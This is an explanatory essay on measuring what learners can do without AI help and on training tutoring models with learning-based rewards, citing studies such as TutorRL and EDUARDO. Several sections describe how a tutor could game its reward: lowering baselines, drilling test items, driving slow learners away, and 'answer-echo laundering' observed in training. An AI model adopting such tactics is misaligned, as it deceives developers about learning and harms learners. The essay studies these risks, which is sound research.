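The set-up probably encouraged this. The chatbot had no access to the problem description, and in the first exercise students were told to ask it for code that it would refuse to write. Some students pressed the button out of curiosity or to check work they had finished. Others were stuck, short of time or, by their own account, lazy, and one student asked not to be given "the option to be lazy."

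Students who used the button in every exercise averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. Kapoor and colleagues can't tell whether relying on solutions held these students back or whether weaker students needed solutions more. Either way, if fading is optional, the people who turn it off may often be those who find the work hardest.

A learner can also open another chatbot. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026), one instructor describes building a tutor for a course of about fifteen students that taught by asking questions. The instructor reports that it was excellent for students willing to engage but useless for those who wanted the answer, because an unrestricted model was "two browser tabs away".

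Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, report a randomised trial with 132 students in an introductory programming course. Each student got one of four chatbots. Two answered only with guiding questions, while the other two gave brief, direct explanations without complete solutions. One chatbot of each kind could see the problem and the student's code.

15% of students said they had also used another chatbot. The rate was highest, at 23% (7 of 30), among students whose chatbot could see their code but only asked questions, though the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. The most common reason for using another chatbot was that the assigned one gave too little guidance. The true rate may be higher, because the analysis excluded students who never used their assigned chatbot, and some of them may have gone straight to another one.

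The question-only chatbots didn't seem to make up for this by teaching more. When Eastwood and colleagues asked students to explain a bug they had just fixed, about half of those with a question-only chatbot gave a full explanation, compared with 61% to 67% of those with a direct one. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and the students took no later test.

Switching tools is a particular problem for a tutor that fades its help. A learner who isn't getting enough help could turn to another tool and paste in the result. CoMeT might treat this as take-up and return to its lightest level of help.

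## How can a user's independent performance be measured, and how could the measure be gamed?

To measure independent performance well, a developer would supervise users while they solved new problems without AI, at least several days after the assistant had helped them. The developer would also need a comparison group to tell whether the assistant made the difference. Few users would accept weekly supervised tests, and even then, one user's results would be too noisy to show much. Most measures that are easier to collect are also easier to game.

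### What each measure costs and misses

| Measure | What the analyst would do | Cost to her | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate test | Write a similar query alone, straight after Monday's report | Perhaps ten minutes | Forgetting |
| Delayed test | Write one a week or two later | Ten minutes and an interruption | People who don't come back for it |
| Near-transfer test | Count first-time customers by age group instead of region | Little beyond the test itself | Whether she can adapt the method |
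| Far-transfer test | Find customers who stopped ordering after a price rise | More time, and a good chance of failing | Small gains on the routine query |
| Randomly withheld help | Write the real query alone on Mondays picked at random | A slower and perhaps worse report | How she would have done after a different kind of help |
| Estimates from logs | Nothing extra | Some privacy | What she can do without the assistant |

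Delay and transfer are separate choices, so one test can combine them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes such a test for people who use AI to check whether claims are true. They would judge new claims without AI, for example 7 to 14 days after practising, and the claims would range from ones similar to the practice claims to ones in another subject. A test after that delay would not show whether an effect lasts for months.

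*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes two experiments that gave delayed tests to people who had used AI, with opposite results. In one, with 211 students, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In the other, with 120 students, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the rest on a surprise test after 45 days. The experiments also used different tasks, so the difference in delay may not explain the opposite results.

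An assistant that withholds help on some occasions should choose them at random, because otherwise it could choose the easy ones. The college placement test in ALEKS, a mathematics program with more than four million students a year, applies the same principle. It adapts most questions to the student's earlier answers but assigns about one in 30 independently of that process.

The assistant could test the analyst without risking a real report. Once she has sent this week's figures, it could give her last March's tables and ask for a count the company already knows. She might not try as hard as she would on a real report, though.

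Randomly withholding help also shows how much the assistant adds. If the analyst's reports are right 95% of the time with help and 70% without it, the gap is 25 percentage points. Trattner calls this kind of gap the tool-removal cost, but warns that it doesn't measure dependence or lost skill. The analyst might have managed only 50% alone a year ago, in which case her skill has grown despite the gap. The gap would also shrink if the assistant's work got worse, so a reward for closing it could encourage bad help.

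### What counts as working alone?

During an outage, the analyst would still have the database's documentation and her old queries. A test without them would partly measure how well she remembers the syntax, so the test's designer has to decide which resources she may keep.

Two proposals from 2026 put this choice at the centre of what they mean by learning. Yan and Gašević (2026), in *Agentivism*, define learning partly by "transfer under reduced support", which means that a person can later explain, adapt or apply what she once achieved with AI, with less support or none. Shintani (2026), in *AI to Learn 2.0*, uses the term "capability residual" for what a person can explain or do afterwards under stated conditions, and grades the evidence for it from 0 to 3. For the analyst, the grades might work like this:

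- 0: she hands in a correct report, which could be entirely the assistant's work
- 1: she says she understands the query
- 2: she explains, under questioning, why it matches the tables on customer number
- 3: she finds the double-counting in an unfamiliar query, in conditions where the reasoning has to be hers

Shintani adds that even the top grade describes only what the learner can do that day. Evaluators would need a later test to show that she retained the skill, an earlier score to show that she improved, and a suitable comparison to show that AI caused the improvement. Both proposals concern what to measure, and neither shows that measuring it helps people learn more.

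The assistant could also use a gentler test than removing help completely, by recording the least help with which the analyst succeeds, on levels like the five that Wood distinguishes. If she needed a demonstration in January and only a general remark in June, she has probably learned something. An assistant that fades its help would collect much of this information anyway. But if its "general remarks" gradually became more revealing, she would seem to improve without learning anything. An occasional test with no help, or with hints whose wording never changes, would guard against this.

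### Normalised gain

Once there is a score from before the help and one from after it, the simplest measure is the difference. But rising from 0.40 to 0.55 is then worth the same as rising from 0.80 to 0.95, although the second person has eliminated three-quarters of her remaining errors. Normalised gain divides the improvement by the room there was to improve:

normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

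If the analyst's score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, her normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, which means she made a quarter of the improvement that was possible. Someone whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 0.25.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) uses this measure as part of the reward for a tutoring model. When a student's score falls, the reward uses the plain difference in scores instead, because the original measure would count a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 as −1 but an equal drop from 0.40 to 0.35 as only −0.08.

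Normalised gain is unstable for people who start with high scores. On a 16-question test, one more correct answer adds about 0.06 to the score. That raises the normalised gain by about 0.10 for someone who started at 0.40, but by about 0.63 for someone who started at 0.90. For someone who started with a perfect score, the formula divides by zero.

### Too few people and too few tests

The better-controlled fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues found an effect of d = 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size with a conventional two-sided test, researchers need about 390 people in each group. If a fifth of the participants will miss the delayed test, researchers need to recruit about 490 per group. For an effect of d = 0.1, they need nearly 1,600 per group before allowing for dropouts.

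Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 in ordinary use, where people mix tools and don't use them as intended, and concludes that such studies need thousands of participants. Smaller studies will often find no significant harm even when there is some. Trattner points out that to show an assistant makes no practical difference, researchers have to state in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

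The problem is much worse for one person. The standard error of the fraction p of n pass-or-fail tests that someone passes is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 16 tests and a pass rate near 50%, that is √(0.25/16), or 0.125, and halving it would take 64 tests. If the analyst passes 8 of 16, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. At one test a week, 16 tests would take nearly four months, and her ability would probably change in the meantime.

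A measured gain includes error from the starting score as well as the final one. If the analyst's scores of 0.40 and 0.55 each came from about 16 questions, her normalised gain of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.26, making it hard to distinguish from no gain. Knowledge tracing can be used to judge whether someone has learned a skill after three answers only because it relies on rates of slips and guesses that are set in advance.

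A developer with many users can average out this noise. If 10,000 users each answer one question and about half answer correctly, the standard error of the proportion correct is 0.005. That is precise enough to compare two versions of an assistant, if the developer assigns users to them at random. But one answer per user gives almost no information about which users learned, so the developer might be able to choose the version that teaches better and still not know when to reduce the analyst's help.

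Simulated students seem to avoid the problem. A language model playing a student can take a test 16 times from the same state, because no attempt affects the next. Developers can also return it to that state and try a different tutor reply. However, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a tutor may learn shortcuts that work only on that simulator.

The analyst remembers the last test and learns from it. Sixteen tests would give her the practice at writing queries that she had been missing because of the assistant, and researchers might credit the assistant for her improvement. Trattner suggests giving an extra test to a randomly chosen part of each group to measure how much people learn from the testing itself. But researchers can't observe the same analyst over the same year with a different assistant, so the assistant's effect on her in particular remains unknown.

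### Judging skill from conversations

Researchers can look for signs of learning in the huge number of conversations people already have with assistants, without taking any of the users' time. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 128,569 conversations about coding and writing. Users elaborated, tested or revised ideas in 4.9% of their messages. The researchers take this as a sign of participation and say it doesn't show lasting learning.

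Some signs in a user's conversations with an assistant do predict how well the user later performs alone. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which people solved a board-game puzzle with an AI assistant and then solved similar puzzles alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time, and it would reveal it if asked.

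In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. Those who later chose at least two of three moves well had more often thought aloud while they had help, with messages such as "I'm thinking 5, it sets up nicely for future opportunities". In the second study, 111 people played Othello:

| Share of the person's messages that… | Correlation with score while helped | Correlation with later unaided score |
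|---|---|---|
| thought aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| asked for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Asking for solutions therefore went with better results during the help and worse results afterwards. One participant, whose messages were "where?!" followed by "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs, then averaged 24 alone. Another asked about general principles and lost the assisted game with 19 discs, but averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best result in the study. This second participant described the assistant as not helpful, which illustrates why user ratings can't replace a test. Li and colleagues picked these two as extreme cases.

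Rewarding an assistant when its users think aloud may not help them learn. The researchers warn that people who think aloud may simply be more engaged, and might have done better alone whatever they typed. Earlier skill didn't explain the correlation between thinking aloud and unaided scores, but the researchers' measures of skill were weak and barely predicted those scores even among people who had no AI.

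If thinking aloud is a symptom, training an assistant to produce more of it would make the sign unreliable without teaching anyone. For example, an assistant might ask the analyst what she thinks before every answer, and she could type "join the tables, I guess" and get the query. In the Othello games, messages that named a move and asked whether it was any good counted as thinking aloud, yet they were much more likely than other thinking aloud to get the answer in reply. Even without gaming, a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in people's ranks, too little for judging one user.

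Counting a user's requests for help can hide differences in how they use that help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) watched screen recordings of programmers learning an unfamiliar library. Four people had the AI write all their code and averaged 39% on a later quiz. Two others also had it write their code, but then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86%. These groups are far too small for the averages to mean much, but counting only requests for code would not distinguish them.

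A similar problem appears in competitive programming, where the main contests ban AI and supervise their finals. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that a larger shift towards an AI-era style of practice was associated with higher team scores at the finals, so practice records that suggest reliance on AI can come from people who are learning well. The paper concludes that an AI-free contest can distinguish ways of using AI that practice records can't.

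Scores from assisted work, by contrast, overstate what people can do alone. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the overestimate for people who had used AI was 0.22 correctly placed objects per minute, or about 6% of the 3.42 they managed alone. It would probably be larger for an assistant that does the whole task.

### Raising the score without teaching

If any of the tactics below raises the reward, training will tend to make it more common, even if the assistant doesn't intend it. "Reasoned" means that the tactic follows from how the measure works, but no one has documented an assistant using it on real users.

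| How the score could rise | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant lowers the starting score | Measure it before the assistant gets involved, with questions as hard as the later ones | Reasoned |
| It drills the test questions | Keep them secret, use new ones each time, and include far transfer | Reasoned |
| It discourages requests, so that users look less reliant | Score what users can do alone, and ignore the number of requests | Reasoned |
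| It favours people who learn quickly | Assign users at random, and count those who leave | Reasoned, though uneven losses of participants have distorted an experiment |
| It takes credit for learning that would have happened anyway | Compare with similar people who had other help or none | Reasoned as a tactic; researchers have observed the unaided learning |
| Users consult another AI during the test | Supervise the test | Observed |

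Macina and colleagues measure the starting score before the tutor says anything, so the tutor can't influence it. With a real user, this works only once. By the analyst's second year, every new starting score comes after months of the assistant's influence. An assistant rewarded for each gain could write everything for her in the autumn, until she forgot how, and teach her again in the spring. If the developer always compared her scores with her first one, the loss from forgetting would cancel the gain from relearning. The analyst could also game the measure by doing badly on purpose to keep getting full answers.

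Drilling is hard to distinguish from teaching, because practising similar problems is a good way to learn. The difference shows when the task changes. If the analyst has only memorised the Monday query, she will fail once the company moves customers' regions to another table. People can also work out answers from other questions in the same test. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, they scrolled back and forth through the quiz to do this, so the researchers split it across several pages. A question bank that an assistant could see during training would reveal much more.

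An assistant could discourage requests by being slow, evasive or tiresome. The analyst's logged requests would then fall each month because she was taking her queries to another chatbot. If she still took a supervised test, it would reveal that she had learned nothing.

An assistant can also raise its average by favouring quick learners if slower ones leave and aren't counted. Suppose half of its users have a normalised gain of 0.25 and the other half 0.05, for an average of 0.15. If the assistant frustrates the slower half until they leave, the average rises to 0.25, although nobody has learned any more. The first fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how badly a comparison can be distorted when more people drop out of one group than another. Developers can't know how the people who left would have scored, but they can report how the result changes under different assumptions,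 as Trattner recommends. Normalised gain also gives developers a reason to favour users who start with high scores, because a rise from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as much as a rise from 0.40 to 0.55.

People improve with practice anyway, so an assistant rewarded for users' raw gains can earn a reward even when they would have improved more without it. Such a reward might have had this effect in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where people with cheap AI help improved, but apparently by less than people with no AI.

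How useful the assistant looks also depends on what it is compared with. Trattner gives an invented example in which people score 70% on a delayed test after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after no extra practice. The AI looks better than no extra practice, but no better than ordinary practice. For the analyst, ordinary practice would mean writing the queries herself, so the developer should also compare the assistant with that.

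### When the user brings another AI to the test

The best documented of these problems is people using a second AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did, including on the quiz. The researchers got reliable results only after moving to a recruitment platform that let them record participants' screens.

The same thing seems to happen on a much larger scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ALEKS's independently assigned questions to compare word problems with problems that involved manipulating a graph on the screen. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but at the time they couldn't easily do this with a graph problem. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to graph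 problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised ones.

For a word problem that 60% of students would otherwise have got right, that means about 53% would get it right under supervision and 74% without it. The supervised estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues also couldn't see who used AI, and four of them work for the company that owns ALEKS. But it is hard to think of another explanation for scores that fall under supervision and rise without it.

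An independence reward based on unsupervised tests could therefore rise while users' skills fell. One company's assistant could even receive the reward for answers that users got from another company's assistant.

Supervision is expensive, and Rismanchian and colleagues note that it would burden the poorest institutions most. They suggest using more problems that students can't paste into a chatbot, but they expect this to work less well as AI systems learn to read screens and operate browsers.

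Supervision at work also gives people a reason to cheat, since the analyst may fear that her manager will see a poor score. Fan proposes that a research team hold the results, separate from anyone who grades or disciplines the people tested, and that nobody use them for high-stakes decisions about individuals. The analyst would then have less reason to cheat by opening another chatbot, though she might also put less effort into the test.

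## What happens when a tutoring model is rewarded for what the learner can do afterwards?

Tutoring models trained on a simulated student's test results have learned to ask more questions and explain less, but only when they were also penalized for giving the answer away. The most developed of these models also stopped setting independent work. A system rewarded for real children's test gains showed no clear benefit on average. A later system raised students' unaided exam scores, but it was rewarded for matching problems to each student's level.

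### A test that rewards telling

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor called TutorRL by having it practise on a simulated student. Both were small language models. They discussed mathematics problems that the student usually failed alone, with up to 16 messages per problem. The student then tried the same problem again several times, with the whole conversation still in view.

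Another language model judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was suitable. The reward was:

reward = s − λv

Here s is the share of the student's final attempts that were right, v is 0 if every judgement was favourable and 1 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty.

Suppose the student gets 90% right after hearing the answer and 60% right after good hints. With no penalty for telling, the reward is 0.90 for telling and 0.60 for hinting, so training favours telling. Hinting gets the higher reward only if the penalty, λ, is above 0.30. On a harder problem, where hints get the student to 10% and telling still gets them to 90%, λ would have to be above 0.80. The right penalty therefore depends on the problem, the student and how good the tutor's hints are.

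| Penalty λ | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations where the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training roughly tripled how often the tutor gave away the solution. Tutors with low penalties also cut the work into fragments such as "2+3=?", which left the student almost nothing to do. Larger penalties mostly reduced giving away solutions, but results were uneven for penalties between 0.75 and 1.25, so choosing a value takes trial and error.

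This test gives full credit for copying, so the falling solve rates don't show that the more restrained tutors taught less. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a proper measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

### Hiding the tutor's words

Macina and colleagues, from the same university, took a step toward this with a training method called EDUARDO. They changed the test so that telling learners the answer would no longer raise the score.

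They describe a tutoring conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to model decisions when part of the situation is hidden. It has these parts:

- The state is the problem, its correct answer, the conversation so far, and what the student knows.
- The tutor observes only the problem and the conversation, so it has to solve the problem itself and work out what the student misunderstands.
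- An action is the tutor's next message.
- The student's reply then produces the next state.
- The reward comes once, at the end of the conversation.

An episode covers one problem. It ends when the tutor closes the conversation or after 11 tutor messages.

The student is again Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The researchers didn't tell it to act confused, so its mistakes are genuine. They also kept its internal settings fixed, so a lesson affects it only through the text of the conversation.

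After the lesson, the student takes a "masked near-transfer post-test". It gets a new problem with the same solution structure, and the program replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" but leaves the student's own messages visible. For the analyst, this would be like taking a test with her own notes but without the assistant's replies.

To build the tests, the researchers had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite existing problems with new numbers or a new story. They kept a rewritten problem only if the model reached the intended answer when solving it from scratch. They also rejected problems that the student already found too easy or that differed too much in difficulty from the original. This left 8,671 pairs.

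The conversation also has to meet two pass-or-fail conditions, which another language model judges by majority vote:

- **Correctness.** The tutor fails if it says something false, or if a student's mistake is still standing at the end.
- **No solution handover.** The tutor fails if it gives the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or sets out the steps so that only arithmetic is left.

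Putting the key step into a question counts as stating it, so the teacher whose question gave the struggling pupil the whole sentence about pit vipers would have failed.

The student attempts the new problem 16 times without the lesson and 16 times with it. The learning gain Δ is the normalised gain between the two scores (the rise divided by the room to improve), or the plain difference if the score didn't rise. The reward R is then:

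R = Δ × e, if the tutor met both conditions and Δ is positive

R = Δ, if it met both conditions and Δ is zero or negative

R = −0.2, if it failed either condition

The factor e lies between 0 and 1 and discourages long messages. It is 1 when each tutor message is under 150 tokens (words or parts of words) and the hidden reasoning before it is under 512 tokens. If every message were 300 tokens, e would be 0.5.

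During development, some tutors got around the masking by telling the student the answer and asking it to repeat it, which put the answer into the student's own messages. Macina and colleagues call this "answer-echo laundering". Tutors that dictate what the student should write therefore also fail the correctness condition.

### Following one conversation to its reward

In the first problem of one pair, m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0, and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. A student could find m with the quadratic formula and square it, but would probably make a mistake. It is much quicker to notice that the equation makes m² − 2m equal to 7, so the answer is 8.

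The test problem has the same structure. If r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0, what is r² − 5r + 10? Since r² − 5r equals 4, the answer is 14. The simulated student solved this in 6 of 16 attempts before any lesson, a starting score of 0.375.

Suppose the student starts with the quadratic formula and gets stuck on the square roots. The tutor asks it to compare the equation with the expression it has to find. The student writes that both contain m² − 2m, which the equation sets equal to 7, so the answer is 8. The tutor asks why it didn't need to find m. The student explains that it could replace all of m² − 2m with a number, and the tutor ends the conversation.

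The program then hides the tutor's two questions but keeps the student's explanation. Suppose the student now solves the new problem in 11 of 16 attempts, a score of 0.6875. The gain is (0.6875 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 0.5. The tutor met both conditions and its messages were short, so the reward is 0.5.

If the tutor had explained the substitution at the start, the student might have written "so m² − 2m is 7, and the answer is 8" and done just as well on the test. The gain would still be 0.5, but the reward would be −0.2. An honest but unsuccessful lesson, after which the student solved only 4 of 16, would receive a reward of −0.125, so these rules penalize telling more than teaching slightly badly.

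### Why the learning reward did not stop the telling

To see what each part of the method contributed, Macina and colleagues trained four versions of a small tutor, one with the full method and three that each left out a different one of its three main parts. They tested each version on 494 new problems. The last column comes from a separate set of real teaching conversations and shows how often a scoring model rated the tutor's reply above a human teacher's.

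| Version | Measured gain | Conversations with solution handover | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without masking | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the two conditions doubled solution handover but hardly changed the measured gain. The low handover figure for the version without masking is misleading, because about a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student blank and so couldn't reveal anything. The messages were blank because the tutor had used up its allowance on hidden reasoning.

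The reward alone could not separate teaching from telling because the simulated student did about equally well after either. Training compares 16 conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's messages in the better-scoring ones more likely. If telling and teaching both earn about 0.24, this comparison does not discourage telling, which fits Macina and colleagues' point that a behavior is not unlearned unless it is penalized.

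This also explains why the penalty in EDUARDO didn't need tuning. In TutorRL, telling raises the first part of the reward, so the penalty has to outweigh that rise. In EDUARDO, telling earns no more than teaching even when it goes unpenalized, so even an unreliable penalty can make teaching the better-rewarded choice. If the judge caught half of the cases of telling, telling would earn 0.5 × 0.24 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.02 on average, compared with 0.24 for teaching.

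The student probably did as well after copying as after working something out because it is a language model and doesn't have to remember anything. A correct method in its earlier messages helps it just as much whether it derived the method or paraphrased the tutor. People, by contrast, usually remember more of what they have produced themselves, which is a large part of the case against giving them answers. The masked test can show that the student wrote something down, but not that it learned anything lasting by doing so.

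The rule against handover therefore came from what researchers already believed about people, not from training. That belief is well supported but has exceptions. For example, a complete worked solution can be the best help for a novice. EDUARDO allows some of this by letting the tutor demonstrate the idea on a different problem.

The comparison also uses one training run per version, at one model size. A doubling of handover is a large difference, but another run might have given a different figure.

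### Tutors that score well with judges

The full method improved most of the tutors that Macina and colleagues trained. On the human teaching conversations, the scoring model scored the smallest tutor's replies higher than the teacher's 78% of the time, up from 30% before training. The largest tutor's rate rose from 82% to 89%, compared with 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But on a second set of conversations, the largest tutor's rate fell slightly, from 84% to 82%, and one of the middle-sized tutors barely changed on either set.

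Another benchmark, TutorMoments, continues real tutoring conversations with a different simulated student. With ordinary instructions, the largest EDUARDO model scored 0.96 out of 1 for scaffolding, compared with 0.60 before training and 0.83 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When the researchers gave every model the marking criteria, Claude rose to 0.98, level with EDUARDO, and scored much higher for rigour (0.92 against 0.67). A capable general model can therefore do much of what EDUARDO does when told what good tutoring involves, but EDUARDO did it without the criteria and with far less hidden reasoning.

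These benchmarks use another model to rate whether a tutor's messages look like good teaching. They don't test whether anyone learned, which is what the reward was meant to promote. Macina and colleagues rely on them because the simulated gain barely distinguishes between tutors. Every competent tutor had a simulated gain between 0.19 and 0.29, and tutors that handed over the solution in 83% to 93% of conversations still had gains of 0.13 or 0.14.

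The handover figures also differ widely between studies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their starting model gave away the solution in 29% of conversations before training. Macina and colleagues, who used a different judge and probably a stricter definition, report 93% for the same model and 83% for TutorRL.

No published test has shown that people learn from EDUARDO. The researchers trained it only on mathematics and with one simulated student, so it may have learned to correct that student's particular mistakes.

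### The tutor stopped setting independent work

Macina and colleagues sorted the largest tutor's messages on TutorMoments into 13 kinds of teaching move, before and after training:

| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify an answer | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |

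The handover rule was meant to reduce explaining and supplying answers, and both fell. The tutor also asked for justification more often, although no part of the reward was specifically for that. The researchers think this increased because it gets students to write down reasoning they can reuse on the test.

The rate at which the tutor asked the student to work independently fell to 0.0%, even though its instructions during training were to prepare the student to solve a similar problem alone.

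This is the most important result for fading. Macina and colleagues attribute it to the length of the training episodes. Each episode ends after one problem, but the benefit of setting independent work appears over several, as the student gets used to working with less help. This explanation is consistent with the reward, though they didn't test it by training a tutor on longer episodes.

The length of the conversations points the same way. Before training, the largest tutor sent about 7 messages per problem and ended 82% of conversations itself. Afterwards it sent 9.5 and ended only 53%, mostly because it ran into the limit of 11. The reward charges for long messages but not for extra ones, so another question costs the tutor nothing and might produce more useful text from the student. (One of the smaller tutors did not talk for longer after training.)

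An assistant trained this way might tutor the analyst well on any one Monday, asking what she thinks the join should match on and why. But it would have learned nothing about when to let her write a whole query without its help, because its training never extended past a single session.

### What an episode spanning many problems would need

The obvious change is to make each episode cover a series of problems. Suppose that leaving the analyst to write a query alone lowers her score on that day's test by 0.05 but raises her score on each of the next nine tests by 0.02. An episode with one problem counts only the loss. An episode with all ten gives a net gain of 0.13, so training would favour letting her write the query alone.

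But longer episodes alone might not bring fading back, because the simulated student would also have to change. EDUARDO's student improves with practice only by having more of its own text to read, and it can't come to rely on the tutor. Even a tutor trained on a hundred problems with such a student would gain little reward by reducing its help. The simulated student would need to learn from doing the work, forget over time, and fail to improve when the tutor does too much. Researchers would have to set the rates of these effects from data on real people, since a tutor trained on the wrong rates would fade its help at the wrong speed.

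The tutor would also need a record of earlier problems. EDUARDO has access only to the current one, so it couldn't take into account that the student had managed the same step alone last week.

The rule against handover would also have to change. Good fading can begin with a complete answer, as it did for the pupil in Collins and colleagues' record. If one handover meant failing a whole series of ten problems, the tutor could never start that way. If the rule applied to each problem separately, the tutor would be penalized on the first few even if the student needed a worked solution. Researchers could allow full solutions at the start and judge only the later problems, but they would then be writing part of the fading schedule themselves.

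A longer series also makes it harder to tell which messages helped. With ten problems per episode, a single final score would cover perhaps a hundred tutor messages. Testing the simulated student after every problem would give the tutor more information. A longer series would also add to EDUARDO's training time, which is already 10 to 12 hours for about 25,000 conversations, each followed by 16 test attempts.

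Finally, Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, describe a system that plans over a whole language course and accounts for the chance that the learner will quit. At each step it recommends a new item or one to review, and its reward combines the value of learning something new with the value of remembering what came before. They report better course completion and final test scores than with other systems, but they evaluated it on 23 million past learning records rather than with new learners.

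That system chooses what to study next, which is much simpler than choosing every word of a conversation, but it shows that a training reward can account for forgetting and dropout as well as progress.

### Fifty years of rewards for lasting knowledge

Rewarding a teaching program for what people remember later is an old idea. In 1972, the psychologist Richard Atkinson described a program for teaching German vocabulary that treated each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. The program received one point for each permanently learned word, and Atkinson used a delayed test to measure permanent learning. Finding the best long-term plan was too difficult, so the program planned only one step ahead, choosing the word most likely to become permanently learned.

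By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments with real learners in which a program used similar methods to choose the order of teaching activities. In about half, the program's order beat every alternative tested. The programs did best on flashcard-like tasks, where there are good theories of memory, and had no clear wins where topics build on one another. Many of the successes were against weak alternatives, such as a random order.

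Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, came closest to training a conversational tutor on real learners' results. Their program taught children aged about 9 to 12 to calculate volume. Each time a child wrote to it, it chose between a direct hint, a guiding prompt, encouragement and a simple smile. Children took an eight-question test before and after, and the reward was:

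- plus 1 for each question that the child got wrong before and right afterwards
- minus 0.013 for each hint
- plus 0.1 each time the child marked a reply as helpful
- minus 8 if the child quit

The penalty for hints is the closest thing here to a direct reward for giving less help, but it was tiny. Ten hints reduced the reward by 0.13, about an eighth of the value of one test question. The reward also ignored questions that a child got right before tutoring and wrong afterwards. If a child by luck got one more question right and another one wrong, the program would still earn a point.

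In the first study, 258 children with the program improved by 0.84 questions on average, and 68 without it improved by 0.44. The difference was not statistically significant. Children with the lowest starting scores seemed to benefit most, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison group had no story and no help, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that the training was responsible.

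The program was still changing its behaviour when the study ended. It had updated itself 28 times, using the results of about ten children each time, and one batch could easily contain stronger pupils than the next. An EDUARDO training run uses nearly a hundred times as many conversations. This is why researchers use simulated students, even though these leave out much of what makes human learning difficult.

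### A field trial in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different use of these methods in ten high schools. The team includes Hamsa Bastani, whose Turkish trial compared an assistant that gave answers with one that gave hints. In the new trial, everyone took the same five-month Python course with the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until students had made an effort. The system being tested controlled only how difficult the next practice problem was.

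It estimated how many serious attempts a student would currently need to solve a standard problem. A language model read each student's successive versions of the code and counted only changes of substance, ignoring corrected typos and spacing. The system then compared the estimate with where the student had started and where she would probably level off:

remaining effort = (attempts needed now − final level) / (starting level − final level)

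The right difficulty level depended on the student's remaining effort. It was easy above 0.6, medium from 0.6 down to 0.4, hard from 0.4 down to 0.2, and very hard at 0.2 or below. If a student started at 5 attempts, was heading for 2, and now needed 3.5, her remaining effort would be 0.5, so she should get a medium problem. The system received a reward of 1 for choosing the right level, and 0.25 less for each level it was off. Before each choice, it simulated ten problems ahead and picked the difficulty with the highest expected total reward.

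So, unlike EDUARDO, the system planned across many problems, but its reward didn't include the exam or any other test of unaided work. Chung and colleagues set the levels by hand, using teaching expertise and a pilot study, because they thought well-matched problems would keep students engaged. In their model, practice always brings a student closer to her final level, so the model can't represent a student who has become dependent on help.

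The researchers randomly assigned students to this system or to a fixed sequence from easy to hard. They analysed 770 of the 1,047 students who took part, excluding dropouts, students flagged for cheating and some others. Similar numbers left each group. In a written exam taken at school without digital devices, students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28, so the benefit could be very small or fairly large. The benefit seemed to go mainly to beginners, who gained 0.22 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing.

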